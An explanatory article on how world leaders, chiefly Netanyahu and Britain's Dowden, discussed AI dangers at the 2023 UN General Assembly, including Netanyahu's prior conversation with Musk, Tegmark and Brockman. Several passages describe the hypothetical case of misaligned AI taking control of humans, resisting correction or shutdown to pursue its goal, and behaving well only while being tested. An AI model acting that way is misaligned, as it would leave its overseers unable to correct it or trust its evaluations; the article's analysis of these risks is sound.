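# Benjamin Netanyahu and other leaders on the dangers of AI at the 2023 UN General Assembly

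## The UN general debate and how AI reached it in 2023

Every September the member states of the United Nations (UN) take turns addressing the General Assembly, where all 193 have a seat, in a series of speeches called the general debate. In 2023 it ran from 19 to 26 September, ten months after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT, and dozens of speakers brought up artificial intelligence (AI). Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister of Israel, warned of wars driven by AI and of machines that could come to control humans. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, quoted a warning of human extinction. Others worried about weapons, jobs or democracy, or asked whether poor countries would get to use the technology.

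### How the general debate works

In the general debate, each government delivers a speech and no discussion follows, despite the name, as Dickinson explained in *What to expect at the United Nations general debate* (2024). A state that objects to something can use a right of reply, but in the hall it can do so only at the end of the day. The Holy See, Palestine and the European Union also speak, along with the member states.

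Brazil speaks first in the general debate, a custom that began in the early years, when no other country wanted to open and Brazil volunteered several times. The United States speaks second as the host country. To order the remaining speakers, UN officials weigh the speaker's rank, geographical balance and when each request arrived, using what UNRIC calls "a complex algorithm" in *Key facts to know about UN General Assembly* (2026). Governments request their places months ahead, and the United Nations (2023) took requests for the 2023 debate from 12 to 23 June.

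The United Nations' *Arrangements for the high-level meetings and the general debate* (2023) set a voluntary limit of 15 minutes per speech and suggested a pace of 100 to 120 words a minute so that the interpreters could keep up, which allows 1,500 to 1,800 words. A red light flashes when the time is up, but no one cuts a speaker off, and many leaders run over. Even so, a 150-word passage on AI takes up roughly a tenth of the allotted time and takes the place of something else, such as a border dispute or a plea for debt relief.

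Speeches in the UN general debate are not binding. Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017) collected 7,314 of them from 1970 to 2014 and argued in *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* that the speeches are informative because they are not binding. Aid donors and voting blocs pressure states over their votes on UN resolutions. Governments face less pressure over their speeches, and can choose their subjects and how long to spend on each. A spokesperson for Germany's mission to the UN told the researchers that the speeches are "the most sovereign thing that a country does" at the UN. Small states in particular use them to raise matters that larger states would prefer not to discuss. In its 2014 speech, Antigua and Barbuda complained that the United States had not complied with a trade ruling that Antigua and Barbuda had won.

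A general debate speech is good evidence of what a government wants the world to think it cares about, but weaker evidence of what it privately believes or will later spend money on. In 2012 Barack Obama told the Assembly that no one could contain a nuclear-armed Iran. A year later he offered Iran diplomacy, while American and Iranian officials were holding secret talks. Baturo and colleagues treat the change of tone as a deliberate signal. Leaders also play to the cameras. Dickinson recalls that Netanyahu held up a cartoon drawing of a bomb in 2012 to warn about Iran's nuclear programme.

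The speaker's rank also matters. A head of state formally represents the country and is usually a president or a monarch. A head of government runs the cabinet and is usually a prime minister. The president holds both offices in the United States and Brazil, but Israel and Britain separate them, so Netanyahu spoke only as a head of government. Deputies and ministers, most often the foreign minister, rank next, followed by the ambassadors who lead each country's permanent mission in New York. An ambassador states the government's position just as a president does, but a leader who raises AI in person puts the authority of the office behind the remark, and the press is more likely to report it.

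Heads of state or government have made up 39% of speakers on average over the years, according to Baturo and colleagues. Vice-presidents, deputy prime ministers and foreign ministers account for about 54%, and ambassadors for 7%. The speakers in 2023 were more senior. Dennis Francis of Trinidad and Tobago, who presided over the Assembly, counted 136 heads of state and government and 40 ministers in his closing remarks, which appear in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Statesmanship to End Geopolitical Deadlock*. If his figure is right, leaders gave more than two thirds of the speeches, since the list had at most 196 places, including those for the three observers.

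### Prepared text, speech as delivered, verbatim record

The prepared text of a UN speech can differ from what the speaker says. Delegations email the text to the UN at least two hours in advance, and the UN holds it back until the speaker has finished. The speaker may skip a paragraph or improvise. The recording captures these changes, and some governments also publish a transcript "as delivered" that includes them.

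The UN later issues a verbatim record. The symbol A/78/PV.4, for example, stands for the fourth plenary meeting of the Assembly's 78th session, and "PV" abbreviates the French *procès-verbal*. The United Nations' *Verbatim reporting* describes the record as an edited transcript. Reporters work from the recording and the written statement, correct the grammar, check quotations and translate whatever the speaker said in another language. The UN now also publishes machine transcripts, which come out much faster, but it warns users not to cite them as authoritative.

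Records of the same speech can differ in wording, as they do for the one António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, gave on the opening morning. He switched to Spanish for his main passage on AI. In the official transcript, *Secretary-General's address to the General Assembly* (Guterres, 2023), he said of his 2017 speech that only two other leaders "mencionaron" (mentioned) artificial intelligence that year. The English verbatim record, *General Assembly, Seventy-eighth session, 4th plenary meeting* (United Nations, 2023), has "uttered", and a same-day report by The Washington Times (2023) has "even uttered". Elsewhere, the verbatim record prints "social responsibility" where the transcript has "[special] responsibility", brackets included. These differences don't change the meaning much, but an argument about a leader's exact choice of words needs the recording, and the English wording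 of a foreign-language speech is partly the translator's. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the president of Brazil, spoke in Portuguese, which is not one of the six official UN languages, and his own delegation provided the English.

### From 2017 to the summer of 2023

Guterres's recollection is the usual measure of how far AI had travelled. The news agency AP gives a figure of three speakers for 2017, which agrees with his if it includes Guterres himself, and found more than 20 in 2023. (Strictly, the secretary-general does not take part in the general debate. He presents his annual report just before it opens, under a separate agenda item.)

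The main change in between was ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Guterres told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that it had reached 100 million users in two months. People who had never read a technical paper, including diplomats, could now type a question and get a fluent answer. At the same meeting, Mozambique's deputy foreign minister began by disclosing that humans alone had written his statement.

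On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the warning that Dowden would later quote. The one-sentence statement called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", on a par with other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio first among the signatories. Both had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. More than 350 people signed in all, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, did not sign.

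The sentence doesn't explain how extinction would come about or how likely it is, and it proposes no policy. These omissions were partly deliberate. A short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement should "open up discussion". The brevity also suited speechwriters, because a minister with 15 minutes could repeat the warning in a few seconds and attribute it to the people building the technology, without having to defend an argument. The sentence also placed AI beside two dangers that the UN already dealt with.

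Seven weeks later, on 18 July, the Security Council, the UN's 15-member body for peace and security, held its first formal meeting on AI. Britain was Council president that month and made the meeting one of its signature events, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The official transcript, the United Nations' *Security Council, Seventy-eighth year, 9381st meeting* (2023), contains most of the themes that leaders took up in September.

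Guterres told the Council that the creators of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that people could misuse AI systems, for instance by using a tool for understanding biology to develop biological weapons. He said the systems were also unpredictable, because their makers were "building engines without understanding the science of combustion". He added that there were no agreed standards yet for testing the most advanced systems, so companies knew far more about them than the governments that were supposed to hold those companies to account.

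Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences made the most drastic claim of the day, that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the near term and the long term. He argued this even though he thinks existing AI processes information without really understanding it. In the near term, he said, a system might exploit human weaknesses without knowing what a human or a death is. In the long term, he said, people have given a superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence in practically every respect) no practical reason to protect them. He did not explain how exploiting human weaknesses would lead to everyone's death, so the near-term half of his argument is harder to assess.

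The governments were more guarded. James Cleverly, Britain's foreign secretary, chaired the meeting and spoke of disinformation and of AI helping those who seek weapons of mass destruction. He announced a summit on AI safety for the autumn. He did not mention extinction, though his colleague Dowden did two months later. Mozambique's deputy minister said states should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk. He added that data, computing power and electricity are unevenly spread around the world. China's ambassador called AI a double-edged sword whose effects depend on how people use and regulate it. Digital Watch's *Insights from UN Security Council's AI meeting, key takeaways* (2023) reports that Russia's representative doubted that the Council should be discussing AI at all and preferred to leave it to specialists for some years.

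### Existential risk, loss of control, misalignment and frontier AI

Four terms from this discussion need a definition, because speakers in September used some of them loosely and others only by implication.

An *existential risk* is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. An extreme example would be a pathogen designed with the help of AI that killed everyone. A terrible war would not qualify if humanity recovered from it. At the UN, "existential" often refers to lesser dangers. On the opening morning, Francis spoke of the "existential threats" of sea-level rise, which could literally make a low-lying island state disappear, but the human species would survive it. When a leader calls AI existential, readers can tell which sense is meant only from the rest of the passage.

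*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Mozambique's deputy minister illustrated this with the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water but cannot stop it as the house floods. A runaway AI system could also do limited damage, such as wrecking a power grid, without threatening humanity's survival.

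*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. For example, a company that wants satisfied viewers might train a video service to maximise the time they spend watching. The service may then learn to recommend whatever makes people angry, because angry people keep watching. Clark's example of a biology tool turned towards weapons is misuse rather than misalignment, because the system does exactly what its user wants. Researchers who fear loss of control usually see misalignment as the most likely cause, but few politicians in 2023 used the word.

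*Frontier AI* refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In September 2023 the standard example was OpenAI's GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. GPT-4 is no longer considered a frontier model.

### A crowded week

Leaders had many urgent subjects to address besides AI. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was in its second year, and Volodymyr Zelenskyy addressed the Assembly in person for the first time since the invasion began. Floods had killed thousands of people in Derna, Libya, nine days before the debate opened, and Guterres began his speech with the floods. He called the overheating planet "the most immediate threat to our future".

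The official theme of the debate was the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims on poverty, health, the environment and related matters that states had promised to meet by 2030. States were badly behind on the goals, and a summit on them took up the Monday and Tuesday. Wednesday had a climate summit, a meeting on pandemics and another on development finance. Many leaders had come to New York mainly for these meetings. The United Nations round-up of that year's speeches focuses on war, climate, debt and the failings of the Security Council, and does not mention AI. AI was more prominent outside the hall, where AP described people racing from one panel discussion on AI policy to the next.

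## What Netanyahu said about AI, and where it came from

Netanyahu addressed the Assembly on the morning of Friday 22 September, the fourth day of the debate. He spoke for 25 minutes, ten more than the voluntary limit, and spent the last six on artificial intelligence, according to JTA's *Netanyahu touts prospects for an agreement with Saudi Arabia*. His office published the official text as *PM Netanyahu's Address to the UN General Assembly*, in which the passage on AI is about 510 words long.

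### The place of AI in the speech

Netanyahu built the speech around a story about Moses. When the Israelites were about to enter the Promised Land, Moses told them that they would find two mountains there, one for a blessing and one for a curse, and that their fate would depend on which they chose. Netanyahu said that the blessing in 2023 was peace between Israel and Saudi Arabia, which he believed was close, and the curse was Iran. He spent the first 19 minutes on these subjects, using a map and a red marker as props, before turning to AI. He called it "perhaps the most consequential development of our time" and said that whether the future proved a blessing or a curse would "also depend" on how people handled it.

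The official text of Netanyahu's speech differs from what he said in at least one place. He told the Assembly that Iran must face "a credible nuclear threat", but the text has "military" and doesn't note the slip. JNS's *In UN speech, Netanyahu threatens Iran with 'credible nuclear threat'* (2023) reports that an adviser later said he had misread the word. Iran's ambassador still complained to the Security Council about a threat to use nuclear weapons, according to The Media Line's *Iran Condemns Netanyahu's UNGA Speech, Seeks UN Security Council Review*. For a disputed word like this one, the recording is a safer guide than either the official text or the UN's verbatim record, A/78/PV.10.

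Press quotations of Netanyahu's remarks on AI differ only trivially from the official text. For instance, All Israel News' *Mankind should pursue 'AI utopia,' Netanyahu tells UN* (2023) quotes him on the ravages of "old age", where the official text has "aging". The sentences about the dangers are the same in both.

### From a few years to adapt to machines in control

Netanyahu began by saying that humanity took centuries to adapt to the agricultural revolution and decades to adapt to the industrial one, but "may have but a few years" to adapt to AI. His timeline is loose, since farming spread over thousands of years. His warning rests on the difference between how long people took to adapt in the past and how long they have now. If societies need decades to change their schools, laws and labour markets, and AI transforms the economy within a few years, they will have to live with a technology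 they are not ready for. Netanyahu did not explain why he expected only a few years, or what adapting would involve.

He then listed five dangers, without giving examples: "the disruption of democracy, the manipulation of minds, the decimation of jobs", the spread of crime, and the hacking of all the systems that modern life depends on. He said these perils "are before us", which could mean they have arrived or lie just ahead.

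Two graver dangers got a sentence each. "Even more disturbing" was the "potential eruption of AI-driven wars that could achieve an unimaginable scale". The phrase "AI-driven wars" is ambiguous. An AI system might start a war by mistaking a false alarm for an attack, or it might speed up a war that people had begun until they could no longer contain it. Near the end of the passage Netanyahu said that AI should prevent wars "instead of starting them", which suggests that he had the outbreak of war in mind, but he did not describe how AI would start one. He did not mention autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. He also proposed no treaty, ban or international body. (Singapore's foreign minister, speaking the same day, was more specific about how AI could cause a war.)

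Netanyahu then said, "Behind this perhaps looms an even greater threat", which was that self-taught machines "could eventually control humans instead of the other way around". By "self-taught" he presumably meant machine learning, in which a system learns its abilities from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. He was warning about loss of control, not extinction, since people controlled by machines would still be alive. Permanent control by machines would still be an existential risk in the strict sense, because it would ruin humanity's future. Netanyahu did not say whether he meant permanent control.

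Netanyahu was less certain about the dangers he ranked as worse. He said the first five "are" before us, but he called the wars "potential" and said they "could" reach an unimaginable scale. He hedged control by machines with "perhaps", "could" and "eventually", and quoting that danger without those words makes him sound surer than he was. The ranking still makes sense, since a person can think a disaster unlikely or distant and rank it as the worst because so much would be lost.

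Netanyahu spent 80 words on the dangers, and his next three sentences were the closest he came to a proposal. He said the world's leading nations, "however competitive", must address the dangers quickly and together, so that the promise of an "AI utopia" does not turn into a dystopia. He named no countries, though the United States and China are the obvious rivals. With "however competitive", he acknowledged the main difficulty, which is that each rival fears falling behind if it slows down and the others don't, but he offered no way around it. He had met Guterres earlier in the week, JNS reports, but he mentioned neither the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, the expert group Guterres had promised from the same podium on Tuesday, nor Britain's coming summit on AI safety.

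### The benefits, and Israel's place among the leaders

Netanyahu spent about 175 words on the benefits of AI, more than twice as many as on the dangers. Eight of the sentences begin with "Imagine", and he joked that it sounded like a John Lennon song. He imagined "finally cracking the genetic code" and adding decades to human life, medicine tailored to each patient's genes, robots that help care for the elderly, and self-driving vehicles that end traffic jams. (Biologists worked out the genetic code in the 1960s, so he presumably meant understanding what all our genes do.) He also imagined personalised education, boundless clean energy, and farms and factories productive enough to end hunger and even scarcity. He said AI would also help people explore space and live beyond Earth.

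Netanyahu dropped most of his hedges when describing AI's benefits. He said they "could all happen", but also that they were "all within our reach", without saying how long they might take. An end to scarcity is at least as speculative as machines that control people, and by his own account it has "eluded humanity for all history". A listener could easily conclude that the benefits were close and the worst dangers remote, although Netanyahu gave no argument for treating them differently.

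"For good or bad", he went on, a "handful of nations" would lead the development of AI, and Israel was "already among them". He was confident that Israeli AI would help all humanity, as earlier Israeli inventions had. His appeal to the leading nations was therefore addressed to a small group in which he included Israel. He offered most of the countries in the hall the benefits of other people's inventions and a general call for world leaders to shape the changes "in a responsible and ethical way". He ended the passage by asking his listeners to preserve human empathy, "which no machine can replace".

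### The conversation with Elon Musk

Much of this had come up four days earlier, on Monday 18 September, when Netanyahu met Elon Musk at the Tesla factory in Fremont, California, for a live discussion on X, the social network that Musk owns. Berman (2023) reported the meeting in *Netanyahu and Musk meet, hold live talk on X about artificial intelligence*. Musk had helped found OpenAI and had announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. The two men talked alone for 36 minutes (transcribed in Rev's *Elon Musk and Benjamin Netanyahu Talk AI and Anti-Semitism*). After a break, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Max Tegmark joined them for another 50 minutes (transcribed in Rev's *AI Safety Panel*). Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI.

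In the conversation with Musk, Netanyahu told the story of Moses and used much of the wording that he would use in New York.

| Subject | With Musk, 18 September | At the UN, 22 September |
|---|---|---|
| Time to adapt to the industrial revolution | "maybe a century" | "decades" |
| Time to adapt to AI | "just but a few years" | "but a few years" |
| Nearer dangers | Democracy, manipulation of minds, crime | The same, plus jobs and hacking |
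| War | "AI-driven wars that go uncontrollable" | "AI-driven wars that could achieve an unimaginable scale" |
| Loss of control | "machines will control humans as opposed to the other way around" | "self-taught machines could eventually control humans" |
| Benefits | Longer life, precision medicine, care robots, farming, factories, traffic, an end to scarcity | The same, plus education, clean energy and space |

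Netanyahu was more careful at the UN. He ranked the dangers, which he had listed without ranking in Fremont, and added "perhaps" and "eventually" to his claim about machines.

Netanyahu attributed that claim to Musk, who had just asked who would be in charge, "the computers or the humans", once something far more intelligent than the smartest person existed. Netanyahu referred to this as "what you said just now, which is the stuff of science fiction". He also attributed the phrase "the end of scarcity" to Musk, but introduced the blessing and the curse as his own wording. He probably did not improvise the rest on stage, because the phrases are too close to those of the speech, and Tegmark later mentioned a list of AI's benefits that Netanyahu had with him before they started. A draft of the speech may well have existed already, and Netanyahu may have been trying it out.

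Netanyahu said much more about how to control AI in Fremont than at the UN. He thought like-minded states could agree fairly easily on a code of conduct, as countries have done for civil aviation, but rival powers would need a stronger motive. He credited the nuclear peace to mutually assured destruction, in which each side knows an attack would bring about its own ruin, rather than to treaties. He coined the term "mutually assured chaos" for the AI equivalent, in which one power strikes, another responds, and a "runaway chain of events" leaves everyone worse off. He hoped this prospect would persuade the major powers to agree on rules. It is also the nearest he came that week to explaining how an AI-driven war might grow, but he left it out of his UN speech. The comparison with nuclear deterrence has limits, because a government can usually tell who fired a missile, while an AI-assisted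 cyberattack may be hard to trace, and deterrence would not work on a system that had escaped everyone's control.

Netanyahu expected the most trouble from rogue states, criminals, "runaway corporations" and even lone individuals. Musk replied that nobody could easily hide a superintelligence, because it would have to run in an enormous data centre. A centre that draws 100 megawatts gives off about 100 megawatts of heat, which an infrared camera could detect from space. Netanyahu compared this to nuclear weapons, where the scientists who design a bomb fit into one room but other countries can find the plants that enrich the uranium. He called it good news that so few actors could build the most powerful AI, since this left some hope of regulating them. But a heat signature shows only that a data centre exists and roughly how large it is, so an agreement on AI would still need some way of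 checking what the computers inside were doing.

### Regulation and extinction on the panel

With Brockman and Tegmark on stage, the discussion turned to who should set the rules. Musk wanted a regulatory agency like those for food, drugs and aircraft, and compared it to a referee in sports. Tegmark wanted companies to show that their most powerful systems were safe before releasing them, as drug makers must. He also described an approach in which an AI system would have to supply a mathematical proof that it met its human makers' specifications. People could check the proof with a short computer program, even if they could never have found it themselves. Netanyahu asked how anyone could know that the proof was beyond dispute, and Brockman cautioned that a proof is only as good as its description of the machine.

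Tegmark had also signed an open letter that year calling for a six-month pause in training the most advanced models. Netanyahu rejected a pause as impossible, saying "we ain't going to get it". He said "the only thing you can do is just accelerate our own efforts", and proposed starting with an agreement among like-minded states before approaching the other powers. He did not say whether accelerating would make those powers more or less willing to cooperate. Brockman also preferred to continue development, though he thought the very largest systems would need international solutions.

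Tegmark thought that humans would very likely go extinct if they waited to see what AI did to them. He pointed out that the Neanderthals died out after a more intelligent species arrived. He also described how people might give up control voluntarily, one decision at a time, because companies that replace workers with machines outcompete those that do not, and armies that hand over control to machines beat armies that keep it. The Neanderthal comparison is weak by itself, because Neanderthals did not design their successors. Tegmark's argument also depends on the premise that people will build machines "that don't share our goals".

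Brockman doubted that AI was developing that way. He brought up a well-known thought experiment in which a machine programmed to make as many paperclips as possible turns houses, factories and people into paperclips. He said the technology did not seem to be on that path, because GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, already picked up nuance and common sense. This is a fair objection to the paperclip story, in which the machine takes its instructions too literally. It answers Tegmark less well, since a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else.

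At first, Netanyahu was unconvinced that AI threatened human extinction. "The problem we have is not really extinction", he said, and asked the others why they thought it was a danger. He then summed up Tegmark's case that machines far outpacing humans might not value "the continued human existence" and might "basically program us out". So he knew the argument that AI could cause extinction before he went to New York, but in his General Assembly speech he spoke only of machines in control.

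### Other contacts with the AI industry

Netanyahu's interest in AI went back at least to June, when he spoke by phone with Musk and, a day later, with Sam Altman of OpenAI. After the call with Musk he described "the dawn of a new era for humanity", JNS reported. He said Musk had emphasized the need for governments to understand both the opportunities and the dangers of AI, and Israel's chance of becoming a significant player. Netanyahu returned to both themes at the UN. He also promised a national AI strategy for civil and security purposes, according to Al-Monitor's *Israel's Netanyahu calls Elon Musk, Sam Altman, pledges national AI strategy* (2023). Musk publicly thanked him for "recognizing concerns about safety of digital superintelligence", as quoted in United with Israel's *Musk*.

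Altman was in Israel at the time and met President Isaac Herzog, but not Netanyahu. Some reports claimed he had declined to see the prime minister. Both men denied this and said Netanyahu had never formally asked, according to The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu speaks to visiting OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, discusses cooperation*.

On 21 September, the day before the speech, Netanyahu discussed AI in New York with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Israel National News reported that he invited Schmidt to join his advisory forum on AI and that Schmidt accepted. All these advisers except Tegmark had built, run or invested in AI companies. Most of them combined high hopes for the technology with some alarm, as Netanyahu did in his speech.

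### Alarm and advertisement

Netanyahu seems to have been sincerely worried. He had been talking about the dangers since June, and he told Musk that AI was "the single most important development in our lifetime". On the panel he kept returning to the question of what would happen if AI destroyed more jobs than it created and a few companies ended up with most of the wealth, which was awkward for a room full of technologists. Although he had built much of his reputation on free-market reforms, he said that governments would then have to make sure people without work had a decent living. Daniel (2023), in *Benjamin Netanyahu fears AI could 'cannibalize' more jobs than it creates*, called him "a remarkably level-headed critic". JTA described him as sitting on the sidelines of the panel, but the transcript shows him asking questions and giving opinions throughout.

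His warning about machines taking control also counts in his favour, because it is an odd way to promote a country's AI industry. He could have praised Israeli technology and promised longer lives without mentioning that danger.

But Netanyahu was certainly promoting Israel as a leader in AI. Before he left for California, he said he would encourage Musk to invest in Israel and that Israel "needs to be a leader in artificial intelligence", in a statement quoted by Jewish Ledger. On the panel he joked that AI stands for "America and Israel" and said he wanted Israel to be among the top three countries in the field. He also praised Israel's military AI, which he said finds and trains talented people very quickly. Four days later he warned the Assembly about AI-driven wars without mentioning that his own armed forces were developing the technology. Fox News (2023) reported that after returning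 home, he announced that Israel aimed to become "the No. 3 country in the world" in AI and that he would soon present a national plan.

The trip had other uses for both men. Musk was facing accusations of antisemitism after spending two weeks attacking the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group. Netanyahu was facing mass protests over his government's plan to weaken Israel's Supreme Court, which opponents saw as an attack on democracy. Globes' *Netanyahu meets Musk was pure public relations* concluded that they had used the conversation to improve each other's image. It noted that Musk said nothing on stage about investing in Israel, though the two also met in private and could have discussed it there. Fortune's *Elon Musk accuses George Soros of wanting 'destruction of western civilization'* (2023) describes the livestream as "sparsely attended".

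At the UN, Netanyahu did not mention the judicial overhaul, while its opponents demonstrated outside. He listed "the disruption of democracy" among the perils of AI, so critics could reasonably feel that he had passed over a dispute about democracy at home. But the omission is weak evidence about his views on AI, because leaders seldom discuss domestic quarrels in the general debate, and he had defended the overhaul at length in Fremont when Musk asked about it.

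Netanyahu could warn about AI and still promote it because he did not believe anyone could stop or slow it. He reasoned that Israel would be safer and richer as one of the leading countries in AI, and would have more influence over the rules. Many people in the AI companies reasoned the same way. The weakness in this reasoning is that every country can draw the same conclusion, and then all of them accelerate while waiting for someone else to organise cooperation. Netanyahu had suggested that cooperation might begin with a code of conduct among like-minded states, but he did not propose one in his speech to the General Assembly on Friday.

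### How the press and the UN reported the passage

Most reports led with Saudi Arabia or with the "nuclear threat" to Iran, and their accounts of the AI passage varied a good deal. Fox News opened its article with a choice between prosperity and "all-out destruction fueled by devastating high-tech wars", which is stronger than anything Netanyahu said. It also said AI took up "the latter half" of the speech, but it took up about a quarter. All Israel News put the utopia, the end of scarcity and the genetic code in its headline and the dystopia in a line underneath.

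Jewish Insider's *Netanyahu bullish on Saudi normalization in U.N. General Assembly speech* (2023) described AI as a threat that could "ultimately subjugate humanity if not addressed properly", which captures the gist of his warning about control but omits the "perhaps". In the Jerusalem Post, Jaffe-Hoffman's *Did Benjamin Netanyahu turn AI into a nuclear weapon?* (2023) read Netanyahu's message as saying that AI, like any weapon, calls for due caution. He had compared AI with nuclear weapons himself in his talk with Musk. JTA noted that he was "largely reprising" that conversation, and quoted his warning about machines in full but the one about AI-driven wars without its "unimaginable scale".

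The UN's own accounts omitted the gravest dangers Netanyahu had warned of, AI-driven wars and machines that control humans. UN News' *Israel on the cusp of historic peace with Saudi Arabia* reported that AI "posed grave dangers" without naming any, and quoted his confidence in Israeli AI. The UN's official press summary of the day, *Weighing Benefits, Risks of Digital Revolution, Speakers in General Assembly Urge Action*, reduced his six minutes to one sentence about acting quickly and together so that utopia does not become dystopia. Digital technology and AI were the summary's main theme, and it opened with an overview of what leaders had said about them. The overview includes remarks on AI by Malta, Singapore, Antigua and Barbuda, Barbados and Britain, but not Israel.

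## Others who warned of extinction or loss of human control

Oliver Dowden spoke for Britain on the evening of the same Friday. He began briefly with the earthquake in Morocco, the floods in Libya and Russia's war in Ukraine, then turned to AI. Dowden (2023), in *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly*, gave AI roughly 1,800 of his 2,100 words, more than three times as many as Netanyahu did. He called it "the biggest transformation the world has known" and said it would change government, relations between countries and the UN. Guterres, Joe Biden and several others also described AI as a grave danger or as something that might escape control, but they did so in a few sentences, while Dowden tried to give reasons.

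### The steps in Dowden's argument

Dowden spread his argument among passages on AI's benefits and Britain's plans, so it is reordered here for clarity. The first premise, which he attributed to many people, is that AI is unlike any other technology because "its creators themselves don't even know how it works" and can't explain or predict its behaviour. Programmers write the procedure by which a model learns, but its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can look at those numbers and read off the reason for a particular answer. Jack Clark of Anthropic had told the Security Council much the same in July.

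Dowden overstated this a little. Developers know how they build and train their models, and OpenAI had used much smaller models to forecast fairly accurately how well GPT-4 would predict text. But developers could not forecast which skills a new model would have, which matters more for safety because a company cannot guard against a skill it doesn't know its model has.

Dowden said that the companies' "stated aim" was to build superintelligence, and that some of the people working on it thought it was "just a few years away". Most companies in 2023 named a lesser goal, artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system about as capable as people at most mental work. But Dowden was not exaggerating by much, since OpenAI had announced in July that it was setting up a team to work out how to control a superintelligence, which it believed could arrive within the decade. The forecasts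 are weaker evidence of how capable AI might become, because the forecasters had an interest in making their products sound momentous.

If people don't understand AI systems that may soon surpass them, governments have more to worry about than today's chatbots. Dowden called such systems "agentic frontier AI", meaning advanced models that pursue a goal through a series of actions instead of only answering questions. He said that this technology "at once surpasses our collective intelligence, and defies our understanding". No system in 2023 surpassed humanity's collective intelligence. Although Dowden used the present tense, he presumably meant future systems, because he had introduced the phrase by speaking of AI's "potential".

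Dowden said the main risks would therefore come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". Misadventure means an accident, as when a system that runs a power grid misreads a sensor and cuts off a city. He was one of the few politicians that year to speak of misalignment, but he did not explain the word. His phrase "human objectives" is also problematic because people's objectives conflict, and a system that faithfully served one government could alarm all the others.

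Dowden's "therefore" is justified for accidents and misalignment, because people are more likely to miss them in a system they don't understand. It is less justified for misuse, since criminals can misuse a tool that its makers understand perfectly. He also left out harm from AI that works as intended. If machines did most jobs well and cheaply, millions of people could lose their livelihoods.

Later in the speech he named the most serious risks that Britain wanted to discuss at its November summit. He said AI could "undermine biosecurity" and make cyberattacks easier, and he warned of "the danger of losing control of the machines themselves". He expected some listeners to dismiss this as sensationalist or science fiction, so he quoted the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023, which he attributed to "hundreds of AI developers, experts and academics". He said that he was no expert,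 but that governments would ignore "this expert consensus at the peril of all of our citizens".

Dowden did not explain how losing control of AI would lead to extinction. The usual argument in 2023 was that a misaligned system far more capable than people would resist correction and take over resources they need to live. Yann LeCun of Meta, who had not signed the statement, objected that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Defenders of the argument replied that a machine wouldn't need such a desire, because more money and computing power would help it pursue any goal, and being switched off would stop it. This reply is logically sound for a machine that plans far ahead and pursues only its goal. In 2023 researchers did not know whether companies would build such machines, and LeCun and the signatories disagreed largely about this.

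Dowden said that governments usually regulate a technology after it has spread, but that this time they had to develop the rules "in a parallel process with the technological progress". They also needed to be able to test AI themselves, because "tech companies must not mark their own homework". Britain had set up a Frontier AI Taskforce to do this. Its advisers included Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano (an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI) and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The taskforce was learning to do "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system or try to provoke it into dangerous behaviour before anyone else does. If a model's makers cannot predict what it will do, as Dowden argued, it is sensible for someone without a financial stake in it to test it. However, testing finds only the dangers that testers think to look for, and a very capable system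 might behave well only while people were testing it.

### The appeal to expert consensus

"Consensus" was too strong a word. Hundreds of knowledgeable people signed the statement, but the signatures didn't show how many others disagreed with it. LeCun was not the only researcher who thought the fear of extinction was misplaced. Others, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, thought it drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. The signatories also agreed on less than Dowden implied. They said that the risk of extinction should be a priority, which someone could believe whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

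A survey gives a better idea of expert opinion than a petition does. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences how likely advanced AI was to have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5%. Nearly half of the respondents gave 10% or more, and a quarter gave zero. They disagreed widely, but a median of 5% is still concerning. Only about one in six of those contacted replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to do so.

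Critics also noted that some signatories ran AI companies and might benefit from strict rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow, or from the impression that their products were extremely powerful. This is a reason to discount what Sam Altman or Demis Hassabis said about the danger, but it applies much less to Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that spring so he could speak freely, or to Bengio, a university professor.

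A month later, Dowden's prime minister, Sunak (2023), also took the risk of extinction seriously in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, but he was more careful. He acknowledged that experts were divided over the risk and that some thought it would never happen, and he told people not to lose sleep over it.

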